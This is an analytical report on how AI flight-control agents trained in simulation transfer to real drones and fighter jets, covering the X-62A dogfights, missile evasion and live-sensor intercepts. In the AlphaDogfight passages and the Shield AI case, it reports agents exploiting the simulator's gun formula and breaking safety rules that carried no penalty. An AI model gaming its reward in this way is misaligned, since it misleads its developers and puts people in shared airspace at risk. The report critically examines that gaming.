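The team had flight data for the airframe but no measurements of how often the detection software failed, so they guessed at its errors and made them large. In the simulated camera, noise grew with distance, boxes stayed off-centre for about a second at a time, and detections arrived up to 0.06 seconds late. At first, missed detections were independent from frame to frame, and the filter compensated for them easily. When the team grouped the misses into longer gaps, the filter struggled and the policy learned to fly more cautiously. Training had ten stages of increasing difficulty, with variation in the airframe set at 25% in the ninth and 30% in the tenth. The policy that flew never got past the ninth stage.

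The first flights against a real drone went badly, and the team couldn't tell why. The policy might have failed to transfer from the simulator, or the camera system might have been losing the target, since the detection software had trouble with a thin winged shape seen from behind.

To test this, the team replaced the real target with a virtual one. A program on the interceptor computed where the virtual drone would appear in the camera's view and passed the resulting box to the filter. The interceptor flew through a stationary virtual target in five of six engagements, according to the team's reading of the onboard video. In the other engagement, it turned away at about 70 metres. The cause remains unconfirmed because the team did not log the filter's output.

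The virtual target then moved around an oval at 8 metres per second. In eight attempts, the interceptor came within 3 metres four times, with a best distance of 0.3 metres. It missed twice, by 5.6 and 7.3 metres, and steered away twice, probably because the filter's estimates were far outside the range seen in training. These flights are good evidence that the policy could fly the real aircraft. Eight attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, because four successes are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 84%.

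The virtual target was also easier to track than a real one, partly because detections never dropped out. In addition, the program placed the box using the interceptor's estimates of its own position and attitude, and the filter used the same estimates to convert the box back into a position. Errors in those estimates would therefore largely cancel out, whereas with a real camera they would shift the target's estimated position.

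The team describes correcting the timing as one of the key steps towards success. On earlier flights, data on the aircraft's motion had reached the network 10 to 20 times a second. The team had randomized this rate in training, but only between 40 and 50 times a second, well above the real rate. An input that counted the time since the start of an engagement caused similar trouble. In flight the controller ran continuously while a human switched its authority on and off, so the count climbed far past its training values and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input. Both faults were simple to fix, but they came from the software around the agent, which someone randomizing mass and drag might not think to check.

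The policy's training had other gaps. In simulation, the learned policy beat two classical guidance methods in most conditions, but it had trained mainly against slower targets. Against a target flying in a straight line at 20 metres per second, it intercepted 70% of the time, compared with 92% for a simple rule that keeps the nose pointed at the target. Training runs also ended at interception, so they didn't cover what happens afterwards. In flight, the policy made an aggressive turn after passing through a virtual target to get it back in view.

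### The same interceptor with its real camera

The team also flew six engagements against a real drone whose pilot steered to avoid being hit. A human aimed the interceptor and gave the policy control only after confirming a detection on the video. The team counted three of the six as successes and used the target's size in video frames to estimate distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres.

None of those estimates would have passed the 3-metre test used for virtual targets. That comparison is a little harsh, because the pilots took over to prevent a collision and the drones came somewhat closer than in the frames used. But the target's flight log failed 17 seconds after launch, so there are no measured miss distances.

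On the first of these runs, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft, which the human operators also mistook for the target. The interceptor chased it and was still flying normally 3.7 seconds after the last detection. On the fifth run, the interceptor kept going in the same way through a detection gap of at least 1.7 seconds, then found the real target again. Training had included many gaps but no false targets, so the policy could learn to continue through a gap but not to break off a mistaken chase. Chasing a bird with an unarmed test drone only wastes a flight, but the same persistence could be dangerous in an armed aircraft, even though it improved performance on the fifth run.

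The team showed with the real camera that the policy could close on a target that a human had already found, but not that it could find a target unaided or reject a false one.

After the flights, the researchers discovered a physics error in their training simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. They take the successful flights as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable up to a point, but the real aircraft was easier to turn than the simulated one. An error in the other direction could have taught the policy to rely on turns that the aircraft can't make. The policy also did slightly worse in simulation once they had corrected the error, even though the task had become easier, as one would expect if training had adapted it to the faulty physics.

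In both simulation and flight, the policy swung the rudder back and forth, with wider swings when it estimated that the target was farther away. The team tested several explanations for this behavior but confirmed none of them.

### What happens when the airframe changes

The interceptor's network moved the control surfaces directly. Sun and Tan instead put a conventional flight controller between the agent and the aircraft in the simulator BVR Sim. The agent chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed and decides whether to fire, and the controller moves the surfaces to make those changes. They trained one policy on the F-16 alone and another on five types of fighter, then flew both in each type against a fixed scripted opponent. In half of the tests, the flight controller used settings made for the aircraft being flown, and in the other half it kept the F-16's settings. The table gives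 the percentage of fights won, out of 960 for each entry, along with the results of a scripted pilot.

| Aircraft flown | Trained on F-16, matching settings | Trained on F-16, F-16 settings | Trained on all five, matching settings | Trained on all five, F-16 settings | Scripted pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 52.9 | 35.7 | 3.8 |
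| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 33.5 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 0.3 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 8.8 |

On the four aircraft it had never flown, the F-16 policy won an average of 45.5% of its fights with matching settings and 13.2% with the wrong ones. The drop varied widely between aircraft. The F-22 went from winning four fights in five to winning none, while the old F-4N's win rate fell by only a few points. Testing the F-4N alone would have made the settings seem unimportant.

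Training the policy on all five aircraft types raised its score in the F-16 itself from about 53% to 66%, but did not help it fly an F-22 or an F/A-18 with the wrong controller settings. Varied training helped the policy handle differences between aircraft, but not a fault in the controller below it.

Chance explains little of this, since with 960 fights each figure is within about three points of its long-run value. It is unclear how much a second training run would have differed, because Sun and Tan could recover only aggregate results from older runs. They published only win rates, which don't show whether the losses came from enemy missiles, poor handling or both. The whole experiment also ran in one simulator, with simplified radar and missiles and incomplete electronic warfare. The 45.5% win rate therefore shows that the policy transferred between simulated aircraft, but not whether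 it would transfer to a real one.

Even so, the experiment matters for moving an agent from one jet to another, because evidence from earlier tests applies to the agent and the inner controller together. When either changes, including through a software update on the same type of aircraft, testers need to check again. A simple first check is to give the new aircraft the agent's typical commands and compare its response with the old one's before anyone flies a mock fight. The move should be easier if the agent commands headings and speeds rather than control-surface positions, provided the inner controller carries out those commands accurately. An agent like the interceptor's, which has no such controller, would probably need a newly fitted simulator and new training for an airframe outside its training range.

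### Radar classifiers trained on simulated images

Researchers can separate the effects of individual errors in a sensor simulation by studying radar image recognition, where they can train a classifier on thousands of simulated images and test it on thousands of measured ones. Flight tests with few engagements don't provide enough data to do this. Most public research uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected by a moving antenna. The classifier has to name the type of vehicle in the picture.

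The public SAMPLE dataset pairs measured radar images with simulated ones of the same vehicle from the same angle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, published by DSIAC, a US defence information centre, calls the difference between the two kinds of image the "synthetic/measurement gap". In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the simulated images alone. A plain network recognised 64% of the measured images. Added noise and other standard training techniques raised this to 91%, which would suggest the gap had nearly closed.

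Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) showed how much that result depended on favourable conditions. SAMPLE's makers had modelled the same individual vehicles that were measured, using notes and photographs to match the details. They had also shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and his colleagues undid the alignment and added other examples of two of the vehicle types. The best score fell from 91% to 49%, or to 66% when training included randomly shifted images.

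The researchers then made a harder training set from 3D models available on the internet, which had mistakes such as a tank turret pointing the wrong way. They tested on MSTAR, a larger collection of measured images of ten vehicle types. The earlier methods reached at most 27% accuracy, or 54% with random shifts. Training had gone smoothly every time, and the simulated results showed no sign of the failure.

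Domain randomization recovered part of the loss. Without it, the researchers had to choose one brightness for the simulated background. The classifier scored 43% when that brightness was close to the real value and 26% when it was far off. Randomizing the background and the radar's resolution and noise removed the need to guess and gave a score of 50%. Adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, added 16 points. A larger network and some averaging raised the score to 75%.

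Part of the remaining error is unrelated to simulation. When the same team trained a classifier on measured images of one T-72 tank, the classifier recognised 93% of new images of that tank but only 72% of images of other T-72s with different equipment. Real training data also come from particular objects on particular days, and accuracy can fall substantially on a new example of the same type.

Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared two radar simulators using the same 3D models and learning method. One looks for a fixed set of shapes that reflect strongly, while the other traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle. Classifiers trained on their images scored 80.6% and 86.4% on MSTAR, and training on both sets gave 87.9%. The researchers report similar results from a trial with another radar and other targets,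 in which the people who trained the classifier had never seen the test data.

*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the benefits and limits of randomization. The study varied how the simulator handles radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. Accuracy was 78% without these reflections, 79% with perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% with rough ground, depending on the roughness. A single classifier trained on a random mixture of nine rough surfaces averaged 86.5%, which matched the best individual surface without anyone having to identify that surface.

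All of these classifiers had trained with randomized noise, resolution and background, but the missing reflections still lowered scores by about 8.5 points. The loss disappeared once the simulator included the reflections and varied them. Randomizing the reflections thus made up for the developers' lack of a ground measurement.

### What this can show about a fighter

Small drones have repeatedly flown using policies taken straight from simulation. Cao, Zhou and Li (2026), in *ASTER*, trained a four-rotor drone to fly loops with a weight hanging from a cable, and the policy worked on the real drone without retraining. Its inputs included the positions of the weight and the next two waypoints. In the X-62A flights, the agent also had the advantage of receiving the position of every object. Huang and colleagues observe that most comparable drone research either stays in simulation or depends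 on indoor or external positioning, and that inaccurate estimates of the drone's own state can make a policy fail outdoors. The evidence that a learned policy can handle a real airframe is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can cope with real sensors.

The failures are more likely to carry over to fighters than the success rates are. A wrong update rate or a false target missing from the simulator could make an agent fail in an aircraft of any size, so both are worth checking for. The interceptor's four hits in eight attempts cannot be used to predict how a jet would perform, because a jet fights at many times the speed and range with a different sensor. In simulation, the interceptor's range estimates already became unstable when engagements began well beyond 150 metres.

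The experiments provide even less evidence about safety. The interceptor was meant to hit its target, and people on the ground kept the aircraft apart by taking back control. Nobody tested whether a learned policy keeps a minimum distance when its track of the other aircraft is wrong. The target's pilot dodged, but no one tried to jam or deceive the camera.

Public data can't fill these gaps because they contain little measured radar data on fighters. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) notes that radar datasets remain scarce in defence research. Researchers often identify aircraft from range profiles, which record how strongly the parts of a target reflect radar along the line of sight. In *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025), the F-15 and F/A-18 profiles come from electromagnetic software, while the measured profiles come from three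 non-fighter aircraft, including a Cessna business jet. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025) uses simulated profiles of F-16s and F-22s and measured profiles of airliners, and adds jamming to the echoes by computer. Open experiments of this kind can test whether a classifier works against simulated jamming, but testing whether it recognises a real fighter that is jamming a real radar requires flying one.

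## Flight tests with simulated opponents, sensors and weapons

Between 2022 and 2025, AI agents flew the X-62A against either a simulated opponent or an F-16 that transmitted its own position, so they never had to find their opponents. The jet and the g-forces on its crew were real, but every weapon was simulated. These flights are the best public evidence on whether an agent trained in simulation can fly a real fighter. They grew out of a fully simulated contest and kept some of its practices.

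### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source flight model. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents that APL wrote for the eight competing teams, from one that flew straight and level to one that had learned by fighting copies of itself. In the final, on 20 August 2020, an agent called Falco from the small company Heron Systems beat an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* reports that Lockheed Martin's agent, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0.

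The simulator gave the agents the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and rates of rotation fifty times a second, with no sensor noise. It also supplied the opponent's remaining "health", which no sensor can measure. The attitude data included the opponent's bank angle, which gives an agent early warning of a turn because a jet usually rolls before it turns. A radar that measures only position and speed does not show the turn until it has begun.

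Banger, the human pilot, also had unusual help. APL intended the headset display to match the agent's information, so it showed the distance, the closing speed and an enlarged image of the enemy aircraft. Better information therefore doesn't fully explain the 5–0 result. Still, Banger had to read a display and move a stick, while Falco received exact numbers and could aim with them.

The simulated gun fired no bullets. An agent did damage whenever it held its opponent inside a cone extending one degree to either side of its nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

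*D* = (3000 − *d*)/2500

This rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. A real cannon shell takes about a second to cover 3,000 feet, so a pilot has to aim at where the target will be, whereas in the simulator pointing at the target was enough. Pointing that precisely still requires accurate data, because a 5-milliradian direction error, as in the earlier radar example, would use up nearly a third of the one-degree margin.

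The formula also rewarded head-on attacks. If two jets fly straight at each other and close at *v* feet per second, an agent that keeps its nose pointed at the other jet does 1250/*v* of damage by the time they are 500 feet apart. At 1,760 feet per second (1,200 miles an hour), that is 0.71. If each aircraft starts with one unit of health, two such passes would destroy the opponent.

Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out nearly head-on shots. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reported that the simulator had neither rule, and that Colonel Daniel Javorsek, then ACE's manager, saw both aircraft break them routinely. Banger thought that years of training under the rules made a human reluctant to take such shots, and that the AI would exploit this reluctance.

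The simulator did have a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost the fight. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents broke this limit almost half the time when defending. Heron worked on the problem before the final, and Falco stayed above the limit even when Banger took the last fight down towards it. The agents had learned to follow this safety rule, but they ignored the two that carried no penalty.

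### The first flights in a real jet

The simulated agents had also trained without rules against overloading the airframe, and developers added them before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small unmanned aircraft first, but the X-62A let it skip that stage and save a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

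The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) also used the jet for its own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). AFRL counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, which Shephard Media's *US Air Force AI-powered F-16 training jet takes the skies* put at more than 17 hours in total. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* instead reports a first AI flight on 9 December, then about eight sorties for ACE and six for AACO by the 16th.

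ACE flew agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL in dogfights against software opponents. AACO's agents spent much of their time on basic flying and navigation, but also flew some fights against a virtual enemy beyond visual range. At that distance, a real pilot gets information about the enemy only from sensors and data links. A fight against a simulated enemy can show that an agent can fly the right manoeuvres, but not that it would fly them at the right time when relying on real sensor data.

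Ryan Hefron of DARPA reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA didn't say what differed or by how much. James Valpiani later mentioned many deviations but gave no worked example. The only specific case a developer has described is Shield AI's problem with closing speed. Van Hamersveld and colleagues published lift slopes and data rates for their small interceptor drone, so readers can see how wrong the simulator was. For the fighter, outsiders can't tell whether the differences were as minor as a slightly slower roll or could have endangered the jet.

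The difference between simulator and aircraft was also smaller with the X-62A than it would be with an ordinary jet. Chris Cotting, director of research at the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that the X-62A runs a simulated F-16 even in studies of the F-16, to remove the quirks of one airframe. The agent sends its commands to this model, and the jet's control system makes the real aircraft move as the model would. If the control system does this accurately, the aircraft responds to the agent much as the simulated one did in training.

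That is a sensible way to run a first test, but Sun and Tan's simulated jets showed that an agent can depend heavily on the controller beneath it. The December flights tested agents working with an unusually capable controller, and the differences Hefron reported appeared even with its help.

### Safety pilots and safety trips

The X-62A's safety pilot, a specially trained F-16 instructor, sat in the back seat. At the end of 2022, only three people were qualified for the role. The person in front, who needed no flying qualification, loaded the agents and chose the tests on a tablet.

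The X-62A also has automatic "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in ACE. He found the trips disconcerting because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse, but he thought they protected the jet very well. The team did not change the trips when it let what Gray called "completely unproven robots" fly the jet.

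Gray rated all of these flights as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. The Air Force could therefore test agents long before anyone could show that the agents themselves were safe. But because the trips and the pilot were there to stop an agent that behaved dangerously, a flight without an accident is mostly evidence that the safeguards work. The number of times the trips disconnected an agent would be more informative about the agent, but officials did not give it when they announced the results.

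### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

For two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Defense News (2024) reported that some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage, and that the two people on board switched between AI agents to compare them. The agents defended first, then attacked, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. Valpiani said the 1,200 miles per hour that officials reported was the jets' closing speed.

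The F-16 sent its state to the X-62A over the data link. Hefron said this had always been the plan, because the team expected perception to be difficult. The War Zone pointed out that the X-62A had no sensors that could follow an opponent all the way around the jet. Hefron's mention of noise and Valpiani's phrase "perfect state data" could both be accurate if the noise was small compared with a radar's errors, but neither officer gave a figure.

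Fighter pilots say "lose sight, lose the fight", and the agent could not lose sight of its opponent, so a win–loss record from these fights would overstate how well it would do against an enemy that transmits nothing. Officials withheld the record for national security reasons. In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), Hefron argued that asking who won misses the nuance of the testing. He told Defense News that the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely. That is a reasonable aim for a research programme, but there is almost no public data on how well the agents fought.

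Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng has said that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, which quotes the figure, doesn't specify whether the engagements were simulated or flown. The 21 test flights that ACE made between December 2022 and September 2023 could hardly have established that rate. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent wins at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 fights without a loss, or more than 140 per flight.

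*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights, and a speaker in DARPA's video reported no violations of the training rules. The agents had broken such rules all the time in 2020, so the developers had made real progress. But the reported closest approach was 2,000 feet, four times the 500-foot minimum, and both jets were sharing their positions. Nobody tested whether the agents would keep their distance when relying on a radar track that was 300 feet off.

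In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat, with a safety pilot behind him, while a Shield AI agent fought a crewed F-16 (Shield AI, 2024). The announcements mention no new sensor and no real weapon.

### Changing the agents between flights

Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the 2022–2023 tests. According to Kohler, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 4,800 per flight. The AACO team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Hefron and Valpiani told Defense News that ACE engineers sometimes loaded new software while the jet was in the air.

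A count of changed lines of code leaves out changes made by retraining. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and retraining can alter all of them without changing any code. The 21 flights therefore tested a succession of agents, and good results with an early version don't automatically apply to later ones.

Shield AI's case study describes this cycle from the developer's side. An agent had to pass tests in simulation, then tests with real aircraft hardware on the ground, before it could fly. The engineers used the 90% and 10% thresholds described earlier to help decide whether the agent was ready. They also checked how smoothly it moved the controls, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed the gun.

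Those percentages depend heavily on the opponent, since an agent that wins 95% of its fights against a weak opponent might win half against a strong one. Shield AI didn't specify the opponents or publish matching percentages from the flights. The thresholds show what the company required before take-off, but not how much performance the agents lost in the air.

After early flights, Shield AI added a limit on closing speed, using a rule of thumb from the test pilots that the jet should slow its approach as it gets nearer the target. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately on later flights, but gives no figures.

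The case study doesn't explain why the agent hadn't learned this in the simulator. One possible reason is the gun formula of 2020. With one unit of health per aircraft, an agent that could hold its aim would destroy its opponent in a single pass at any closing speed up to 1,250 feet per second, about 850 miles an hour, so it had little reason to slow down. Shield AI bought Heron, Falco's developer, in 2021, but it isn't public whether the later training used a similar gun model. The published fix was to add a human rule to training. If an unrealistic gun caused the problem, the rule would have suppressed the behavior without correcting the gun model.

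The ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), integration software from Johns Hopkins APL, connected every developer's agent to the X-62A. While building it, APL developed simulated weapon models, implemented the training rules and safety protocols, and set up the communication links. ADOM also gave the pilots and the ground team a shared picture of each test. Mike Avera, APL's technical lead for ACE, said the agents couldn't fly the jet without it.

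APL had built the 2020 simulator, continued to develop the programme's virtual environment and supplied some of the agents. Common software makes results from different developers easier to compare, but it can also hide errors. If the weapon model used to train an agent also scores its shots in flight, any mistake in the model affects both training and scoring. An agent that has learned to exploit the mistake will do so again in the air, and the software will record a kill. However many flights the team makes, only evidence about the real weapon can expose this kind of error.

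### Have Remy: escaping a simulated missile

For Have Remy, the Test Pilot School's 2025 missile-evasion project, engineers from Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced-projects division, developed dozens of AI agents and trained them with domain randomization. The best agents moved on through increasingly detailed simulations. At the last stage, the school's students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to feel in the air.

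Participants told Aerospace America that at least five agents reached the final phase, which consisted of about six flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points. That is about 17 per flight, and roughly 20 per agent if the team divided them evenly among five.

The participants judged each agent by whether it behaved in the air as it had in simulation, and they agreed that it did. They did not judge the agents by how often they survived, partly because some scenarios offered no escape. Survival would also have been a worse measure for their purpose, because the survival rate against a missile that exists only in software depends on how good the programmers made the missile. Comparing the flown manoeuvre with the simulated one focuses more on the aircraft.

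Lockheed also tested software that monitors how closely an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation. A natural way to do this is to start the simulation from the same conditions as the real test point and measure how far the two flight paths diverge. The company calls the result "robust sim-to-real transfer", but it has not released how large the differences were or how large a difference it would have counted as a failure. The public evidence for a match is therefore the judgement of the people who took part. They were well placed to judge, though some of them had also built the agents.

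Even a perfect match between behaviour in the simulator and in the jet does not show that an agent flies well, because the agent could fly the same poor manoeuvre in both.

Most of the manoeuvres were familiar to the crews. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, described agents rolling the jet upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. At times he didn't recognise their manoeuvres as traditional ways of evading a missile. To turn left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick, which presses the crew into their seats. Once, an agent instead banked right and pushed forward, so the wings pulled the jet left and down while the crew floated out of their seats. Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled a big outside turn that ended in a dive.

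The manoeuvre may have been a useful shortcut, since it let the agent start descending without first rolling the jet over. It may also have been a quirk of training in a simulator, where it couldn't make anyone sick. A designer would want to know which, because aircraft and people both tolerate much less negative g than positive g. By the project's own measure, the manoeuvre was a successful transfer if the agent had done the same thing in simulation, however strange it felt in flight, and a warning sign if it hadn't. It isn't clear from Wang's recollection whether the agent had done it in simulation.

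The missile warning in the Have Remy flights was simulated, so nothing on the jet detected a missile. The flights therefore provide no evidence on how an agent would handle a warning receiver that is often wrong. Public descriptions sometimes credited the agent with more than it did. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reported that the onboard AI detected the missile, and OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, described a warning coming in and the aircraft responding in a way that kept the pilot alive.

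The Aviationist (2026) adds that real missile evasion also involves chaff, flares and jamming. The published results cover only the manoeuvring. In combat, manoeuvres and countermeasures interact, because a turn that works against a missile whose seeker has a flare in view may fail against one still following the jet.

After a flight, Lockheed's engineers recreated the agent's real behaviour in the simulator, found faults, and had updates ready within hours. This is a good way to correct a flight model, since every sortie produces new measurements of how the jet moves, but it cannot correct the missile model because no real missile was launched.

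### How strong the evidence on flight control is

The best argument that flight control transfers is that several different teams managed it. One agent could have suited the X-62A by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain so many. Agents from four ACE developers and AFRL flew the jet in December 2022, and Lockheed's followed in 2025. Search describes how another group, from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got a newer type of neural network, the liquid time-constant network, into live flight within six months. These teams didn't all use the same training methods or networks, and their published accounts report no loss of control.

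AACO's agents later flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, they had first gone through millions of hours of simulation, sorties on the X-62A and ground tests with the Valkyrie's own hardware. How much retraining the new aircraft required is not public. Still, the flight makes it harder to attribute the earlier successes to the X-62A's special control system alone.

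The flights also tested whether the agents could cope with measurements of the jet's own speed, attitude and acceleration from real instruments with real delays, and they could. For anything outside the aircraft, the agents relied on a computer program or a cooperating F-16. No false track ever reached them, so the flights did not test whether an agent would chase one or reject it.

These flights tested weapons even less, because no agent released anything from the aircraft and software decided every kill and escape. The flights are therefore strong evidence that agents can fly a fighter, but the claim that they can use one in combat still depends on the sensor and weapon models used to train them.

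## Flight tests with operational sensors and live missiles

From mid-2025, testers began replacing those models with real equipment. Agents in Sweden and California steered fighters towards aircraft that the fighters' own sensors were tracking, and an agent in Florida took control of a standard F-16. Uncrewed jets from Australia, Turkey and the United States also fired real missiles. The US Air Force calls its version of these jets Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which are semi-autonomous and accompany crewed fighters.

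| Test | Target | Source of data on the target | Weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripen E with Centaur, June 2025 | Real Gripen D, human pilot | Onboard sensors, with outside help in some runs | Simulated |
| Kizilelma, late 2025 | Real aerial target | Probably onboard sensors | Real missile |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | Real target drone | A crewed F/A-18F | Real AIM-120 |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Real T-38 | Infrared pod on the X-62A | None reported |
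| First VENOM agent flight, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Digital | Software | Real AIM-120, inert |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Digital | Software | Real AIM-120 |

No aircraft in the table, except possibly the Kizilelma, used its own sensors to find a real target and then fired a real missile at it. Nobody has reported jamming in any of these tests.

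### An infrared sensor and a live target

For the HAVE HEAT flights at Edwards Air Force Base, the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, an operational infrared search and track (IRST) sensor made by Lockheed Martin. A T-38, a small jet trainer, acted as the enemy aircraft. The pod tracked the T-38 and passed the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into what Lockheed Martin (2026) calls a tactical intercept position. The agent completed 27 intercepts over eight flights.

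Everything between the target and the aircraft's controls was therefore real. The agent's flying also affected the sensor data, since a turn could change the pod's view of the T-38. A recording played to an agent on the ground can't reproduce that effect, because the recording stays the same whatever the agent does.

The agent also worked without an active radar, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. An IRST sensor alone gives no direct measurement of range. One remedy is to fly sideways and watch how far the target's direction shifts. If the aircraft moves a distance *b* across the line of sight and the direction to a stationary target changes by an angle *θ*, the range is roughly

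*R* = *b*/*θ*

and an error Δ*θ* in the angle produces a range error of about

Δ*R* = (*R*²/*b*) Δ*θ*

If a target is 20 km away and the angle error is half a milliradian, a jet that moves 1 km sideways can work out the range to within about 200 metres, but moving only 100 metres leaves an error of 2 km. A target flying at 200 metres per second covers 800 metres in the 4 seconds that the jet might need to fly that kilometre, so the tracking software has to work out the target's motion and distance together. It usually starts by assuming that the target flies straight.

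An agent can complete an intercept without solving this problem. If it keeps the target in the same direction while the two aircraft approach each other, it is on a collision course, whatever the range. But that course is close to the worst one for measuring range, because an unchanging direction provides almost no information about it. The target's growing brightness gives only a rough clue.

This affects safety more than performance. The agent reached the T-38 jet 27 times, which is good evidence that it could use a real sensor's directional data, but much weaker evidence that the track's range was accurate enough to enforce a minimum separation such as Shield AI's 1,000 feet. Lockheed Martin and the Air Force have not said whether the agent received a range, where any range came from, or what kept the two jets apart. The feeds were classified, which may be why.

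They have not published the number of attempts either. The 27 reported successes could have come from 27 attempts or 40, so nobody outside the project can calculate a success rate. Ron Fehlen of Lockheed Martin said the company's AI could "effectively and reliably" connect sensor data to action. The flights support "effectively", but supporting "reliably" would require a count of the failures and a definition of a successful intercept.

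The T-38 target was also there by arrangement, and nobody has reported that it used flares or jamming or tried to evade. A lone scheduled aircraft gives an agent little opportunity to pick the wrong target, a mistake that van Hamersveld's small interceptor made when it chased what may have been a bird. It isn't public whether the agent had to find the T-38 or whether the crew had confirmed the track before handing over control.

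These are reasonable limits for a first attempt. Lockheed Martin said it aimed to show that the aircraft and its software could use real sensor data to inform the agent's behaviour, and the team did that after only three months of integration and ground testing. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* contrasts the flights with earlier ones that relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. The agent coped with whatever noise, delay and gaps the pod produced in these conditions, and no earlier X-62A flight had tested that.

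A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, used the same jet that month. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes it as a test of a third-party developer's agent, new processing chips, and stricter rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user. The Air Force has not said whether those rules ever used the infrared track. If they used only the X-62A's own position and speed, the uncertain range did not affect them.

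### A Gripen with help from outside

Ten months before HAVE HEAT, the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested an agent with live sensor data against a real opponent. The agent, Centaur, came from the German company Helsing. It flew Saab's current fighter, the Gripen E, in a beyond-visual-range (BVR) contest over the Baltic Sea.

Saab (2025) reports three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Only the third focused on Centaur's performance against a real aircraft, an older Gripen D with a human pilot. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two took place "via a simulator". Since Saab counts all three as flights of the Gripen E, the jet was most likely real and its opponents in the first two were simulated.

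On the third flight, Saab tracked the Gripen D with sensor data in real time. According to Helsing (2025), Centaur continuously processed inputs from onboard sensors. Neither company named the sensor, but Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, later gave radar as an example of Centaur's onboard inputs, so radar is a reasonable guess. In *AI on wings*, Nilsson (2025) also lists a second source, a fused picture of the situation that might come from an airborne early warning and control aircraft, which carries a large radar and monitors the fight from a distance.

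If that second source, a radar aircraft outside the fight, keeps sending updates, the agent loses much less information about the enemy's position when it turns its own radar away. According to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), both Gripens had such support, which provided extra targeting data as well as command and control.

Saab therefore switched off the command-and-control data in some runs to see how Centaur managed without it, and also varied the starting distance, speed and angle. The runs without the data are the most informative about transfer, because they remove a source of information while the rest of the fight stays much the same. Saab didn't publish how the results changed. A missing data feed is also an easier problem than a false one, because an agent can learn to fall back on its own radar when a feed stops, but plausible wrong positions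 give it no such cue.

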